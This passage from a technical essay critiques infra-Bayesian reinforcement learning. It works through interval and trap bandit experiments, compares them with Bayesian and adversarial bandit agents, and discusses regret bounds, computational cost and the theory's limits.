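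The agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, including things that a better hypothesis would have described. Its pessimism is therefore not limited to what it cannot know, as one defense claims. In the meteor example, the designer could have prevented the pessimism by supplying the weights.

### The interval bandit

In a paper for a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference, Aryal and colleagues tested their small infra-Bayesian agent on two bandit problems. In the first, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round, and the agent knows only the two ranges. The agent always pulls arm 2 because its minimum probability is higher. It would do so even if arm 1 kept giving rewards more often.

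Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities. A Bayesian agent certain of the wrong pair always pulls arm 1 and can lose up to 0.5 per round relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2, because its expected reward is 0.6 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. A sharper test would use ranges on which these two agents would choose differently, such as 0.3 to 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.6 for arm 2.

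The objection to averaging that Kosoy raised with Filan does not apply here if the Bayesian also pulls arm 2 every time, because arm 2 yields a reward of at least 0.4 regardless of why the agent chose it.

Regret is also an awkward measure for an agent that maximizes guaranteed reward. An agent that randomly pulls arm 2 with probability 0.625 each round loses at most about 0.19 per round relative to the better arm, if the environment can't predict each choice. Its maximum regret is lower than the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.3, even though it guarantees a reward of only about 0.36.

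Aryal and colleagues say that refusing to learn is correct here, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. This is right for an agent whose only hypothesis consists of the two ranges and that wants its guarantee to hold from the first round, but it isn't true of infra-Bayesian agents in general. If H also contains hypotheses that set higher minimums for arm 1, and arm 1 always pays 0.7, an agent with low infra-regret must eventually earn nearly 0.7.

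The adversary can do only limited harm to such a learner. Suppose arm 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4 per round, while arm 1 gives an average of 0.7 for 1,000 rounds and 0.3 from then on. An agent that stays with arm 1 until that arm's overall average falls to 0.4 leaves after another 3,000 rounds. By then it has collected as much reward as arm 2 guaranteed over all 4,000 rounds.

### The trap bandit

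In the second problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000, but in a "safe" world it doesn't. The published figures are consistent with a 1 percent chance of this catastrophe and runs of 100 rounds. With that chance, each pull of the 0.7 arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average relative to the other arm, while each pull of the 0.3 arm in a safe world loses 0.4.

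The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The greedy Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. The table gives each agent's total regret, measured against a player who knows the world fully.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
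|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. Thompson sampling, which means acting in each round on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

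The Bayesian agent can be cautious without an accurate prior. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm is worth 0.7 minus 10 times the probability it assigns to a risky world, and the other arm is worth 0.3. It therefore avoids the trap whenever that probability is above 4 percent. A designer who knew nothing about the risk and chose 50 percent would get an agent about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, and it would lose about as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment shows that maximin protects against a prior that puts the risk below 4 percent, but not that it improves on every reasonable prior.

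It also doesn't test the learning guarantee. The infra-Bayesian agent has a single belief that covers both safe and risky worlds, and the guaranteed reward under that belief is about 0.3 per round once the agent knows which arm is which. In a safe world the agent earns about 0.3 per round, so it has almost no infra-regret, but its regret relative to an agent with full knowledge keeps growing by 0.4 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is linear.

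### What separate hypotheses would change

Suppose the designer makes "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses. If each also specifies the probabilities for the two arms, both are complete, and the agent that minimizes prior-weighted regret is a Bayesian agent that plans ahead. The designer again must choose a weight for the risky hypothesis, but this weight matters less as the horizon grows.

Suppose a policy finds the better-paying arm, pulls it until the first catastrophe, and then switches permanently to the other arm. In a safe world, it loses reward only while telling the arms apart. In a risky world, the first catastrophe comes after 100 pulls on average, so the expected loss is at most about 960 however long the agent plays. Average regret therefore tends to zero in both kinds of world. Permanent caution loses 0.4 per round in a safe world, or 960 after 2,400 rounds and 400,000 after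 a million.

The Bayesian with the wrong prior behaved much like this policy, and did badly because 100 rounds is too few to benefit from the information. A general regret bound might need a far longer run to be useful. If rewards are rescaled so that the worst possible is 0 and the best is 1, the loss from caution shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.0004 per round. A regret bound of 10√T, averaged over T rounds, falls below that only after about 600 million rounds.

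All this depends on the agent surviving the catastrophe. If the catastrophe ended all future reward, the two hypotheses would no longer be learnable together, because a risky world looks like a safe one until the catastrophe happens. The designer would have to decide in advance whether to risk losing almost all reward or to give up 0.4 per round in safe worlds.

### Do ordinary methods already give as much?

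When there are only a few actions, simple methods largely meet the guarantee. A policy that usually picks the action with the best average reward and occasionally explores meets it for every bandit hypothesis. An adversarial bandit algorithm can even handle repeated versions of Newcomb's problem by treating each complete policy as a single action. But it learns by trial and error alone, and its regret grows with the number of policies.

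The coarse grid for Kosoy's traffic lights has 83,521 settings, so adversarial regret over T days is about √(83,521 × T), ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing the two traffic totals added 0.16 to the promised value, and average regret per day falls below that amount only after about 3.3 million days. An agent with hypotheses about the totals can generalize from a few settings to all the others, which is the main practical reason to prefer partial hypotheses to blind trial and error.

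The advantage of infra-Bayesianism is less clear in problems with several steps per episode. Tian and colleagues derived what is in effect an infra-regret bound for Markov games without using infra-Bayesian theory, and their algorithm is efficient. Infra-Bayesianism adds general conditions for learnability and a common definition that covers Markov games, linear bandits and complete hypotheses. These help researchers see which problems are learnable, but they don't yet give a better practical algorithm for Markov games.

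### Computation and evidence

Many of the strongest bounds come from algorithms that no computer could run on problems of realistic size. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles finitely many outcomes, a few hypotheses, and problems whose state does not change. Large hypothesis classes, continuous states and function approximation, for example with neural networks, remain open, and work on multi-step decisions is under way.

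Storing a belief as the corners of a single set could also take a lot of memory. Updating adds no corners, but a weighted mixture of 20 hypotheses with two corners each can start with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. A program could avoid this by storing the hypotheses separately and finding the minimum within each one, which requires only 40 corners.

Neither bandit experiment tested an algorithm with a proven infra-regret bound on learning which of several partial hypotheses holds. A more informative test would use a problem with thousands of related actions and a part of the environment that no hypothesis describes. It would compare such an algorithm with an adversarial bandit algorithm and with several Bayesian agents, each with a different reasonable prior. Success there would be evidence that partial hypotheses speed up learning, whereas a two-armed bandit can provide little evidence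 of this.

In 2023, *Performance guarantees* called the guarantees that anyone could then prove for general environments "pretty weak," though it said the theory was plausibly a step forward. Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have since supplied explicit regret bounds, a test of learnability and an efficient algorithm for a special case. These results address much of the complaint that the theory had many definitions and few results, but they leave open the post's main question of what class of hypotheses would be sharp enough for the real world and small enough for an agent to use.

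A different criticism concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which an agent values the computations that the universe runs. Under its mathematics, such an agent can act only as if no event had negative value. It would accept an ice cream even if doing so created people who suffer. One reply is that resources are finite, so creating suffering leaves fewer resources for something good. That doesn't help if the suffering is a by-product of something the agent values. This problem doesn't affect the regret bounds for ordinary rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither the best policy nor the regret.

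It is also unclear how much a theory of ideal agents reveals about real ones. Perfect chess play avoids a four-move checkmate, and strong programs are close enough to perfect play that one can expect them to avoid it too, even though they can't search the whole game. There is no comparable evidence that trained neural networks are close to agents with low infra-regret. Supporters of the theory hope to build advanced systems on principles they understand, which would require efficient algorithms for much richer classes of hypotheses. Alternatively, they hope to learn in what respects deep learning approximates the ideal, which would require a much better mathematical theory of neural networks.
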